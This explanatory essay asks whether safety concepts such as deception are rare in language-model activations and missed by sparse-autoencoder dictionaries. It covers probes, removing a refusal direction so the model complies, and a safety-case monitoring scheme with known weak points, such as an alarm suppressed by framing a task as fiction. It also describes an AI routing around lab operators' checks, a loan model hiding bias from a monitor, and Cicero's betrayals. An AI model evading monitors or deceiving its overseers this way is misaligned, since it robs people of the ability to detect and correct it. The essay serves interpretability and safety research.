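# Are Safety-Critical Concepts Rare in the Activations of Language Models?

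## What "rare" means for a concept inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability research tries to work out which of them correspond to French, to a bug in a program, or to a lie. Much of the interest in this work comes from AI safety. If a model planned to mislead its users, or behaved well only because it had recognised a test, its words would be poor evidence of this, and researchers would want to detect it in the numbers instead.

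One widely used method is to compile a large inventory of the concepts a model uses. These inventories are incomplete, and they tend to lack the concepts that come up least often. Some researchers therefore worry that the inventories lack the concepts that matter most for safety. Others reply that people have always written about betrayal, manipulation and violence, so a model that learned from human writing must represent these things constantly. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people use "rare" to make several different claims and words like "deception" to refer to several different things.

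### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector for every token, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. They depend on context, so "bridge" produces different activations in a travel guide than in a dentist's notes.

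A single number in the vector seldom corresponds to a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, a particular mixture of all the numbers. The directions overlap a little, which causes interference, but the arrangement works well enough as long as only a few concepts are active at any one token.

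A feature is a direction in activation space that represents something recognisable and is active on few tokens. Definitions vary, though. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be split into simpler ones, and they allow that some may match no human concept. Nearly every feature is rare in absolute terms, including those for the Golden Gate Bridge and treachery. The question is whether safety concepts are rarer than the rest, and rare enough for the tools to miss them.

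### How a dictionary rebuilds an activation

The inventory is called a dictionary, and the usual way to build one is to train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. For an activation vector x, the rebuilt version is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is the unit-length direction of one feature, and each f is a nonnegative number that measures how strongly that feature is active on this token. The autoencoder computes every f from x by taking a weighted sum, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f values. The penalty drives most f values to zero.

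Suppose a toy model has three numbers per token and a dictionary of five features. At one token, x is (2.0, 0.9, 1.1), and the offset is (0.5, 0, 0). Feature 1, for questions, has the direction (1, 0, 0), and feature 2, for bridges, has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder gives both features a strength of 1.5 and the other three a strength of zero, so the rebuilt vector is (0.5, 0, 0) + (1.5, 0, 0) + (0, 0.9, 1.2) = (2.0, 0.9, 1.2). The squared error is 0.01, and a researcher can tell from the two active features that the token belongs to a question about a bridge.

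If we delete the bridge feature, the rebuilt vector becomes (2.0, 0, 0) and the squared error on this token rises to 2.02. But training averages the error over all tokens. If bridges come up on one token in a million, losing the feature raises the average error by about two millionths, and a dictionary with limited room can reduce the error more by using the slot for a more common feature. A concept can therefore be missing from the dictionary even though the model represents it well.

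Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The team counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left about 12 million alive features, and only these count towards the dictionary's useful size.

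### Activation density

The activation density of a feature is the share of tokens in a given body of text on which the feature is active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4o with 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on each token, so the average density is about one token in 33,000. For the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, the average density of alive features is below one token in 40,000.

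Some features are active far more often than these averages, and others far less often. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a common form of the sparsity penalty controls only the average density, not the spread, so a dictionary can contain features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" only for these features.

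The rarest features are harder to detect. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100 million, scattered at random. The chance that it is never active in a sample of 10 million tokens is about 90%, so the usual test would most likely classify it as dead. This test can't reliably distinguish extremely rare features from useless ones, which is a problem if the extremely rare features are the ones being studied.

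Density also depends on the text used to measure it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* made some of its measurements on 100 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web pages, and other text would have given different figures. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two datasets by looking for the features whose frequency differs most between them. When one set of responses had a deliberately casual tone, a feature for slang and informal speech stood out.

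The difference between web pages and chat logs matters most here, because chat logs contain special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and ordinary web pages don't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), which compares a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) with its chat-tuned version, looks at how many of the features specific to the chat version activate mainly on these markers. Such a feature can have an ordinary density on chat logs and be almost absent from web pages. Suppose a feature is active only on two marker tokens at the end of every harmful request, and one conversation in a hundred, each 500 tokens long, contains such a request. Its density is 2 in 50,000 on the chat logs, or one token in 25,000, which is close to the averages above, and roughly zero on raw web pages.

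The figures also change when the same requests are given to a different model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) gave harmful and harmless instructions to Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and to its chat-tuned version, and read both through one dictionary, trained on the base model and web text. For each version, it listed the 64 features whose activity rose most on the harmful instructions. The two lists shared 5 features. Some of the difference may come from formatting, since the chat version's input had chat markers and the base version's had a plain line break. Even so, a claim that a concept is rare in activations is incomplete unless it names both the model and the text.

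### Three claims that sound alike

"Deception is rare" can mean that people seldom write about it (rare in text), that the model seldom represents it (rare in activations), or that the researcher's tool has no feature for it (missing from the dictionary). An experiment on refusals shows why it is a mistake to infer one of these from another.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. To find how it represents a harmful request, they first subtracted its average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Deleting the resulting direction from the activations makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so the model represents the concept and its behaviour depends on it.

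They then trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the same layer of the same model, with the same settings. One learned from 400 million tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other from 400 million tokens of chat logs. The chat dictionary had a feature that was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The closest feature in the web dictionary was active around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it represented harm as a subject rather than a request to do harm. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to reconstruct the refusal direction better than one feature from the chat dictionary did.

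The proposed explanation, an intuition not backed by a count, is that harmful text is common in the Pile while harmful instructions are much rarer. If it is right, the three claims are clearly distinct here. Harm is common in the text but instructions to do harm are rare, the model clearly represents harmful requests when users make them, and one of the two dictionaries has no good feature for them. A researcher who had only the web dictionary could easily have concluded that the model had no distinct representation of harmful requests. The usual quality scores would not have revealed much of a problem either, since on chat logs the web dictionary accounted for 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary. This was one small model with one training run per dataset, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Practice has moved in the direction the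 result suggests, and the dictionaries that Google DeepMind (2025) released for its Gemma 3 models come with tools aimed at the chat-tuned versions.

A concept without its own feature in a dictionary may still be represented there. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them. The dictionary may have captured the others through combinations of broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. One concept can also be split across several features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to eleven finer ones in the largest. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore uses "latent" for the component a dictionary learned and "feature" for the property of the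 model it may capture, and notes that a more specific latent can absorb a feature. An absence may also be an accident of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the reproducibility of individual features keeps improving substantially as a dictionary sees more activation data.

### Linear probes

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe to detect it, without needing an inventory. This simple classifier, trained on labelled activations, multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Smith and colleagues trained one to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 labelled examples. They tested it on prompts from other datasets, some of them disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. Given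 one harmful and one harmless prompt, the probe ranked the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. The best single dictionary feature did much worse, and further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The activations therefore contained the information in a form that a weighted sum could extract, but the dictionary did not isolate it. Smith and colleagues do not settle why. The dictionary may have failed to learn a concept the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe assembled one from many other concepts. However, probes need labelled examples and detect only what someone has thought to label.

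### Four kinds of safety concept

Discussions of "safety-relevant features" usually run together several things that have little reason to be equally rare.

The most familiar kind is the topic concept, meaning a concept that text is about, such as lying in a novel or a news report. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for treacherous turns, and one of the passages that activate it most strongly is a complaint about companies that win everyone over and then bring in advertisements once they dominate the market. The complaint is about betrayal, but the model is not betraying anyone when it processes it.

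A model's own intention is what it is aiming at in the current exchange, as opposed to an intention it reads or writes about. For example, a coding assistant might tell a user it has run the tests when it has not, and represent this as a way to get the work accepted. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". The novel and the coding assistant both involve deception, but only experiments can show whether a model uses the same direction for both.

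Situational knowledge is what the model represents about its own circumstances, such as that it is an AI, that it is in deployment, or that an oddly tidy scenario is probably a test. There is plenty of text near this subject, including stories about robots and forum threads about chatbots. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, the features that activated concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. Recognizing that the current conversation is a test is a narrower concept than any of those.

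Finally, hazardous facts are specific pieces of technical knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, such as the particular change that makes a given pathogen spread more easily. The general subject of biological weapons is a topic concept, and Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for it, but that feature could be strongly active on a newspaper article that contains no hazardous facts.

The three senses of "rare" are not equally easy to apply to these four kinds of concept. Word counts in a large body of text can measure how rare topic concepts are and, with more difficulty, how rare hazardous facts are. They help little with a model's own intentions, which depend on what the model does in use rather than on what people have written. Density can in principle measure the rarity of all four kinds, but only on text where the concept could occur, and only after someone has found the right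 direction to measure. The question is therefore which of the four kinds are rare, and whether they are rare in text, in activations or only in the dictionaries.

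## Arguments for and against expecting safety concepts to be rare

Dictionaries list far fewer concepts than their models know about, and much of the worry about safety concepts rests on that gap.

### The dark matter argument

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah used San Francisco to illustrate how many features a dictionary can miss. His team's dictionary had found about 13 million features, including some for the city's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and about which streets cross. Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If each has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, or more than a billion. He also suspected that models have "memorization features", each active on almost no text. He called the undiscovered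 features a kind of dark matter, since researchers can infer that they exist but may never be able to observe them.

The argument has three premises: the model has learned many more specific things than the dictionary lists, each of those things has its own feature, and dictionaries find features roughly from most to least frequent. If all three are true, most of a model's features are rare and current tools miss them.

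The weakest premise is that each thing has its own feature. A model could represent a particular coffee shop by combining broader features, as Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary may have done with the London boroughs that had no feature of their own. We could then infer little about how many features a model has from the number of facts it knows. The hundredfold figure is a rough guess, since Olah's note appeared in a collection meant to be read like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting.

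The premise about frequency has a clearer basis. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat a dictionary as a fixed budget of entries to divide among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to

1 / i^(1+α)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly frequencies fall. If every feature is simply present or absent, one entry is enough to capture it, and a dictionary with N entries does best by covering the N most common features. With α = 0.5, the value in one of their simulations, a feature a hundred times further down the list is a thousand times rarer. Finding it takes a hundred times as many entries, and also enough text for it to appear.

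Some features, however, can vary continuously, like a position on a circle, instead of being simply present or absent. A dictionary can cover the circle with a few entries or with dozens, each covering an arc, and every extra entry reduces the error a little. If these gains shrink slowly enough, the dictionary reduces its error more by dividing a common feature's circle into finer arcs than by learning a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature behaved this way, and a dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million features.

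They don't know whether real dictionaries have this problem. When they trained small dictionaries on artificial shapes whose points also varied in distance from the center, the gains from adding entries leveled off early. The problem would be mild if real dictionaries behaved the same way. But if it does occur, a very large dictionary could lack a safety concept that isn't especially rare, because the entries went to finer slices of something common.

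Olah added in parentheses that the rare features are "less important, since they're uncommon". That is true if importance means contribution to the model's average performance, but safety also depends on how much harm each occurrence does. Suppose a company's models process a trillion tokens a day, and a feature for planting a security hole in someone's code is active on one token in 10 billion, or 100 tokens a day. Deleting it would barely change the average prediction error, but each of those tokens could be part of an attack on a real system. Dictionary training also gives rare features less weight, because it weights each error by how often it occurs.

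Still, most rare features are probably as harmless as the coffee shops, and the argument gives no reason to think that safety concepts are among the rare ones. It applies best to hazardous facts, which, like the coffee shops, are specific and seldom mentioned, and worst to topics such as betrayal.

### The common-topic argument

Templeton and colleagues argued the opposite about topics. Representing common topics helps a model predict text, and human writing often describes betrayal, flattery and killer robots. A dictionary that finds common concepts first should therefore find these. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, sycophancy and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and wrote that this was unsurprising.

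The argument is strong for topic concepts, but its last step can still fail, as it did when the dictionary trained on web text lacked a good feature for harmful requests. A feature may also cover only part of its topic. For example, a feature that is active only on passages about betrayal might still be inactive on most such passages. Another note in the *Circuits Updates* collection distinguishes a feature's specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, from its sensitivity, the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to check, because researchers can read the passages on which the feature is active.

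For each concept, the team measured sensitivity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 passages of 128 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. This still didn't produce enough passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. They also found some evidence that broad topics are spread over several features. A researcher who finds one feature labeled "deception" therefore doesn't know how much of deception it covers or, if the relevant kind of deception is rare, how to find enough text to measure this.

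The argument is much weaker when extended from topics to a model's own intentions, though there is a plausible case for extending it. To write a con man's dialogue, a model has to keep track of what he knows, what his victim believes and what he wants her to believe. Training might well reuse those representations when the model itself misleads a user, since learning separate ones would take up capacity. In that case, the features learned from crime novels would be active when the model lied, and the abundance of crime novels would make those lies easier to detect.

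The argument does not guarantee this reuse, and Templeton and colleagues did not claim it. They were more interested in when the features are active, and noted that a feature for dangerous AI might be active simply because the model is explaining that its training made it harmless. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) also provides early evidence against relying on labels, reporting that features automatically labeled "deception" were rarely active while models lied strategically.

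### Features that should almost never be active

Some safety features have to be rare because of how researchers want to use them. The clearest example is their use in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular purpose. In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be capable of catastrophic harm and of sabotage, such as hiding their abilities during tests or undermining the people who oversee them. One, by Roger Grosse, relies on interpretability. Anthropic presents it as hypothetical and says that none of the sketches fully succeeds.

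In this sketch, the developers train dictionaries on every layer of the model and list human concepts related to sabotage. They then look for matching features in two ways. A weaker, trusted model labels all the features, and the developers also check which ones become active when they instruct the model to misbehave or alter its activations so that it does. Finally, people sort the results into two groups:

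| | Features of moderate concern | Features of high concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Deception | Intent to carry out a harmful plan |
| Expected in harmless use | Yes, sometimes | Almost never |
| Response when active | Alert the user and, with permission, log the text | End the session and investigate |
| Response to repeated activity | Look for a problematic tendency | Withdraw the model and return to a weaker one |

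Withdrawal would follow if the features of high concern were active "more than a handful of times" in deployment. Readers of the sketch asked how a dictionary could learn such features in the first place:

1. A feature of high concern is almost never active in harmless use.
2. A dictionary can only learn features that are active on the text it is trained on.
3. So a dictionary trained on harmless use will not contain the features of high concern.

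The conclusion follows, but only for dictionaries trained on harmless use. Developers could instead train the dictionary on the model before safety training and hope that its features still work afterwards. They could run transcripts of harmful behavior, written by people or other models, through the model and train on the resulting activations. They could also prompt the model to misbehave, though a model that will attempt a catastrophe when told to has a more basic safety problem.

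All of these methods assume that the feature is the same on the chosen text as it would be during real sabotage. They also face a dilemma, which the sketch lists among its limitations. A feature for intent to carry out a harmful plan would probably be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. If it is, there is plenty of text from which to learn it, but it can't be used to trigger an automatic shutdown because it is also active in harmless use. If it isn't, it would make a good alarm but couldn't be learned from fiction.

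The dilemma is less serious for features of moderate concern, which developers can allow to be active in harmless settings. A model might lie while playing a shady car salesman, or in Mafia, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Developers could learn a deception feature from these examples, but they would have to test whether it is also active when the model assures a user that code with a hidden security hole is safe.

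That test is hard to run. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs is reasoning about what an opponent will think. It is often unclear which of these a language model resembles. They discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications, with rewards that favored certain nationalities and a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored countries more critically, which might be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit that training rewarded. The car salesman is ambiguous too, since the model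 may be following an instruction to write his lines without intending to mislead anyone. They accept that training on simple cases and hoping for transfer has often worked in machine learning. Without clear examples of strategic deception, however, nobody can check whether this approach has worked for detecting it.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes the related point that linear probes shift the work of understanding a model from building the detector to validating it. Probes perform well where researchers have labels. The probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers judged this insufficient as a robust defense, and it would be far too weak for the safety case. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million responses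 are deceptive. Such a probe would catch nearly all of them, but it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. A rule that tolerates five false alarms in 10 million responses needs a false-alarm rate of one in 2 million, which is 20,000 times lower. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the deception.

One reply to the dilemma is that the alarm could be a rule that combines several features, such as "the feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not". Suppose the intent feature is active in one response in 1,000, and 999 out of every 1,000 of those are fiction that the model represents as fiction. The rule would then trigger on one response in a million, so the concept of high concern would be rare, but only as a combination of features that are each common enough to learn.

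Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a similar monitor in *GAVEL*, using a trained classifier instead of a dictionary. They chose a set of ordinary elements, such as making a threat or processing a payment, and wrote or generated hundreds of short sentences for each. They asked the model to think about the element while revising each sentence, recorded its activations, and trained the classifier to recognize every element at each token. Users combine the elements into rules with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule against phishing applies when the model is creating content and the content tells somebody to click on something or hand over personal information.

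The classifier was trained on only one element at a time, but in 54% of the malicious conversations it detected, it flagged several elements as active on the same token. This is decent evidence that a monitor can detect combinations of elements without training examples of each combination. But the rules target misuse such as scams, where the model carries out a user's scheme, so the result is weaker evidence about a model's own plans.

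The "not" condition in the fiction rule is also a weak point. If the dictionary has no good feature for fiction, novelists will set off the alarm. If the fiction feature activates too easily, a user can suppress the alarm by asking for a story, and a model can suppress it by treating a real task as fiction.

The sketch also proposes a way to ensure that the dictionary sees enough text. Developers would measure how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular context, and how many times a dictionary must encounter a feature to learn it. If a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and the dictionary needs 100, a random tenth of the model's training text should be enough. The reasoning is that a deliberate backdoor probably needs fewer examples than accidental misalignment, so a dictionary that can catch the backdoor should catch the misalignment too.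 According to the sketch, however, the numbers might be impractical. The proposal also assumes that models learn harmful behavior from examples of it, but a capable model might not need any.

### Deception built from ordinary concepts

Some alignment researchers argue that a model could deceive people without using any concept of deception. In many situations, misleading the people in charge would help a system reach its goals. A capable system is good at finding and using such facts, and it does so with general methods, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Training can't remove these methods without making the system worse, because they are also useful for honest work. A series of individually innocent steps could therefore end in deception.

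One thought experiment imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology lab and whose developers have trained it to drop any thought that resembles deception. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays, and it finds that the delays come from human operators checking the instructions. Its training cuts off any thought about getting around the operators, so it restates the problem as an abstract network, in which some points stand for the operators and the weights on the links stand for how carefully each one checks. It then searches for the fastest route through the network, which is to wait for a particular weekday and to send a dozen small requests first. The system has found a way to avoid oversight using the same method it would use to route internet traffic. Its learned block on deceptive thoughts did not apply because it had never had to work on networks.

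If models work like this, there is no deception feature that could be rare or common. Deceptive behavior would be rare even though every concept involved was common. A dictionary could then be complete and still contain no feature to monitor for deception, so adding more features, the obvious response to the dark matter argument, would not help.

However, the thought experiment depends on strong assumptions. The detour through the network happens only because training has blocked the direct route. A model without that block would presumably think about the operators directly, and its activations might show this. Even in the story, the system represents who checks its work and how carefully, so a rule about combinations could in principle catch it if someone had thought to write one. The argument is also partly testable. The safety-case sketch assumes that, in models deliberately trained to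 misbehave, deactivating the features of concern will prevent the harmful behavior. If deception consists only of ordinary concepts, deactivating a "deception" feature should leave the behavior intact, and the only deactivations that stop it should also damage the model's general abilities. A successful test on a few such models would not rule out other models reaching the same result by a different route.

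*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) makes the argument more carefully. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and aims, whereas interpretability describes its computation. Sometimes the two descriptions correspond closely, as with the refusal direction. But a state such as deceptive intent might consist of several simpler states, or the model might represent it in several overlapping ways. It might also have no representation of its own. For example, a chess program that picks the better move by searching through possible continuations "knows" that the move is better, but no single number in it records that knowledge. In the discussion that followed, one author said that something like the refusal direction need not exist for every state that researchers care about.

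Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal, may be a real example. On one account, it honestly tells other players its current plans, then recalculates and attacks them anyway. This deceives them even though the system never represented a lie. A participant in the discussion of *There doesn't need to be a deception module or a deception neuron* believed this account and asked whether anyone had confirmed a rival one, in which Cicero sincerely promises not to attack in a given situation and then attacks when that situation arises.

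*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* proposes looking for the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as modeling other people's beliefs, modeling oneself, pursuing a goal over a long period and reasoning without showing it. Researchers can't safely wait for many real cases of scheming from which to build a classifier, but models probably use these abilities often enough to study now. However, the same abilities are useful in honest work. A good tutor also models what a student believes, so a detector for that ability would be active through most of a lesson.

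## Counts of safety topics in text, and the dictionary size they imply

The dark matter argument and the common-topic argument both assume that a concept's frequency determines whether a dictionary has a feature for it. If so, we could settle much of the disagreement about topic concepts by measuring how often people write about a subject and how often they must write about it before a dictionary of a given size has a feature for it. Researchers have measured the second quantity for ordinary nouns. They have measured the first for some safety topics but not for others, such as deception.

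### How common a noun has to be

Templeton and colleagues noticed that their dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet almost always had a feature for chemical elements that training text mentions often, but lacked features for elements that it mentions rarely or never. To measure this, they chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They preferred concepts that a single word names without much ambiguity, and they wanted a wide range of frequencies.

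To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained each feature based on the text that activates it. A human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would have failed, while one that mentioned them and "especially" Feynman would have narrowly passed.

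They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data for the name with a space on either side. The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the chance of finding a feature rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve. The four categories passed the 50% mark at similar frequencies. In each of the three dictionaries, that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

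| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Alive features | One over the alive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2% | About 1 million | One in 1 million tokens |
| About 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | One in 2.7 million tokens |
| About 34 million | 65% | About 12 million | One in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one, but it captures concepts only about four times rarer, because most of its features are dead.

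London boroughs are probably close to this limit, since about 60% of them have features in the largest dictionary. If the experiment's results for cities also hold for boroughs, a typical borough's name occurs slightly more often than once in 12 million tokens. A place mentioned that often has a roughly even chance of having its own feature.

### Where the threshold might come from

Templeton and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that the pattern is connected to Zipf's law. This is the observation that in many large collections, such as the words of a language, the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Suppose again that a dictionary with N alive features covers the N most common concepts. If the most common concept has frequency c, the nth has frequency c/n, so the rarest concept in the dictionary has frequency

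c / N

The measurements fit this formula if c is slightly below one, though Zipf's law does not determine c. If concepts were English words, c would be about 1/20, since roughly one word in 20 is "the", and a dictionary would include concepts about 20 times rarer than those it actually includes. The gap probably arises because a dictionary also needs features for grammar, formatting, tone and narrow subdivisions of common concepts. A noun that occurs once in 12 million tokens would be about the 600,000th most common word under Zipf's law, but it may be somewhere near the 12 millionth most common thing the model represents.

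Templeton and colleagues write only that there "appears to be" a systematic relationship between frequency and dictionary size. They observed it in three dictionaries of one model, and the largest had only about eleven times as many alive features as the smallest.

The derivation also assumes that a dictionary learns concepts strictly in order of frequency. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Position*. They created artificial data with 800 known features in ten groups of 80, made the groups' frequencies follow Zipf's law, and trained a dictionary with room for only 80 features. The number of dictionary features a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another received about 25 times as many. If real dictionaries behave this way, rare concepts need a larger dictionary than the one-over-N rule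 predicts.

They also found that rare features are less reliable even when a dictionary includes them. They trained three dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, a small open model, each from a different random starting point, and matched features across the runs. They then measured how closely the directions of matched features agreed, with 1 meaning identical. Features active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million averaged 0.51, while the most common features averaged 0.96. One dictionary is therefore weak evidence about a concept near the threshold, because a second run might give a different answer.

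### Limits of the noun experiment

Searching for a name between two spaces is a crude way to count mentions. It counts "lead" the verb as well as lead the metal, and it misses names followed by a comma or a period and passages that describe a city without naming it. These errors probably matter little for a threshold on a logarithmic scale, since even a count that is off by a factor of two would shift the threshold by less than the difference between the smallest and middle dictionary sizes.

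The coverage test could be wrong in either direction. It would miss a concept's own feature if that feature were only the sixth most active on the last token. It could also count a concept as covered when it has no feature of its own, because the rater accepted features for part of a concept. This makes little difference for zinc but could make a large difference for manipulation.

A more serious problem is that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model's training data from the effect of the dictionary's. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so an element that is rare in one is rare in the other. If an element has no feature, the model may never have formed a clear representation of it, or the dictionary may have seen too few examples to learn the representation that the model has. The difference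 matters because researchers can easily give a dictionary more examples of a missing concept, but they can't do the same for a model that is already trained.

### Counts of harmful text

Several groups have counted harmful material in the web text that language models learn from. Most wanted to remove text that a model should not imitate, so they counted harmful material rather than the concepts a model would need to represent to cause harm. Few used mentions per token, the unit in the noun experiment.

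How common toxic language appears to be in a corpus depends on the unit counted. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an early audit of corpora such as C4, OpenWebText and the Pile, reported the percentage of documents with at least one toxic passage, using a list of terms and, separately, a classifier. It also reported the number of toxic mentions divided by the number of tokens in the corpus. A long novel and a short forum post each count as one document, but the novel is far more likely to contain at least one toxic sentence. A corpus of long documents can therefore have a higher percentage of toxic documents than a corpus of short ones, even if toxic sentences are equally common in both.

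Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, provide the most useful figures. They took a million web pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two collections that others had filtered from it. A prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted every page into one of three classes for each of five kinds of harm. "Toxic" pages promote or enable the harm, "topical" pages discuss it neutrally, and the rest are safe. A guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, for example, and a history of riots in the United States is topical. These are the shares of pages they found:

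| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, any kind of harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, any kind of harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Toxic, illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Topical, illegal activities | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The filtered collections contain much more neutral discussion of harm than the raw archive. Mendu and colleagues explain that quality filters remove shopping sites and keep news, health and law, where such discussion is common. Filtering can therefore make harm a more common subject, which supports the common-topic argument. About one page in ten in FineWeb contains neutral discussion of some kind of harm.

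These percentages are approximate. Two experts labeled 491 pages for comparison. Of the pages that the prompt marked as toxic, 87% were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages. It found only 61% of the pages with hate and violence, partly because it mixed up reports of hateful statements with the statements themselves. Harm was also far more common in the 491 pages than on the web, so a larger share of the pages flagged on the web would probably be mistakes. The study covered only English.

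In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) counted mentions per million tokens, which is closer to the unit of the noun experiment. They wrote a list of roughly 50 short phrases for each of 14 categories of harm and searched their training text for exact matches. The list for non-violent crimes includes "credit card fraud" and "phishing attack", and the one for indiscriminate weapons includes "nerve agent".

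This method measures how often certain phrases occur more than how often a subject is discussed. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "do it yourself" and "give up", which presumably appear mostly in text about other things, such as home repair and dieting. A crime novel, meanwhile, could describe a dozen murders without using "murder someone" or any other phrase on the list for violent crimes. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a corpus than for estimating how common a subject is. Maini and colleagues made such a comparison and found that harmful phrases became much less frequent after a language model rewrote the text to explain its risks.

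### Text about AI systems

Text about AI systems that deceive or escape their makers could teach a model those concepts, and also that AIs behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the second possibility in *Alignment Pretraining*, and had to find such text to do so.

Their keyword blocklist removes any document that contains one of about 220 terms, including the names of fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organizations, and technical terms such as "RLHF" and "transformer". It also removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of more than 300 ominous words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The two words can be anywhere in the document, so the blocklist would probably remove a report on a robot soccer tournament for containing "robot" and "goals".

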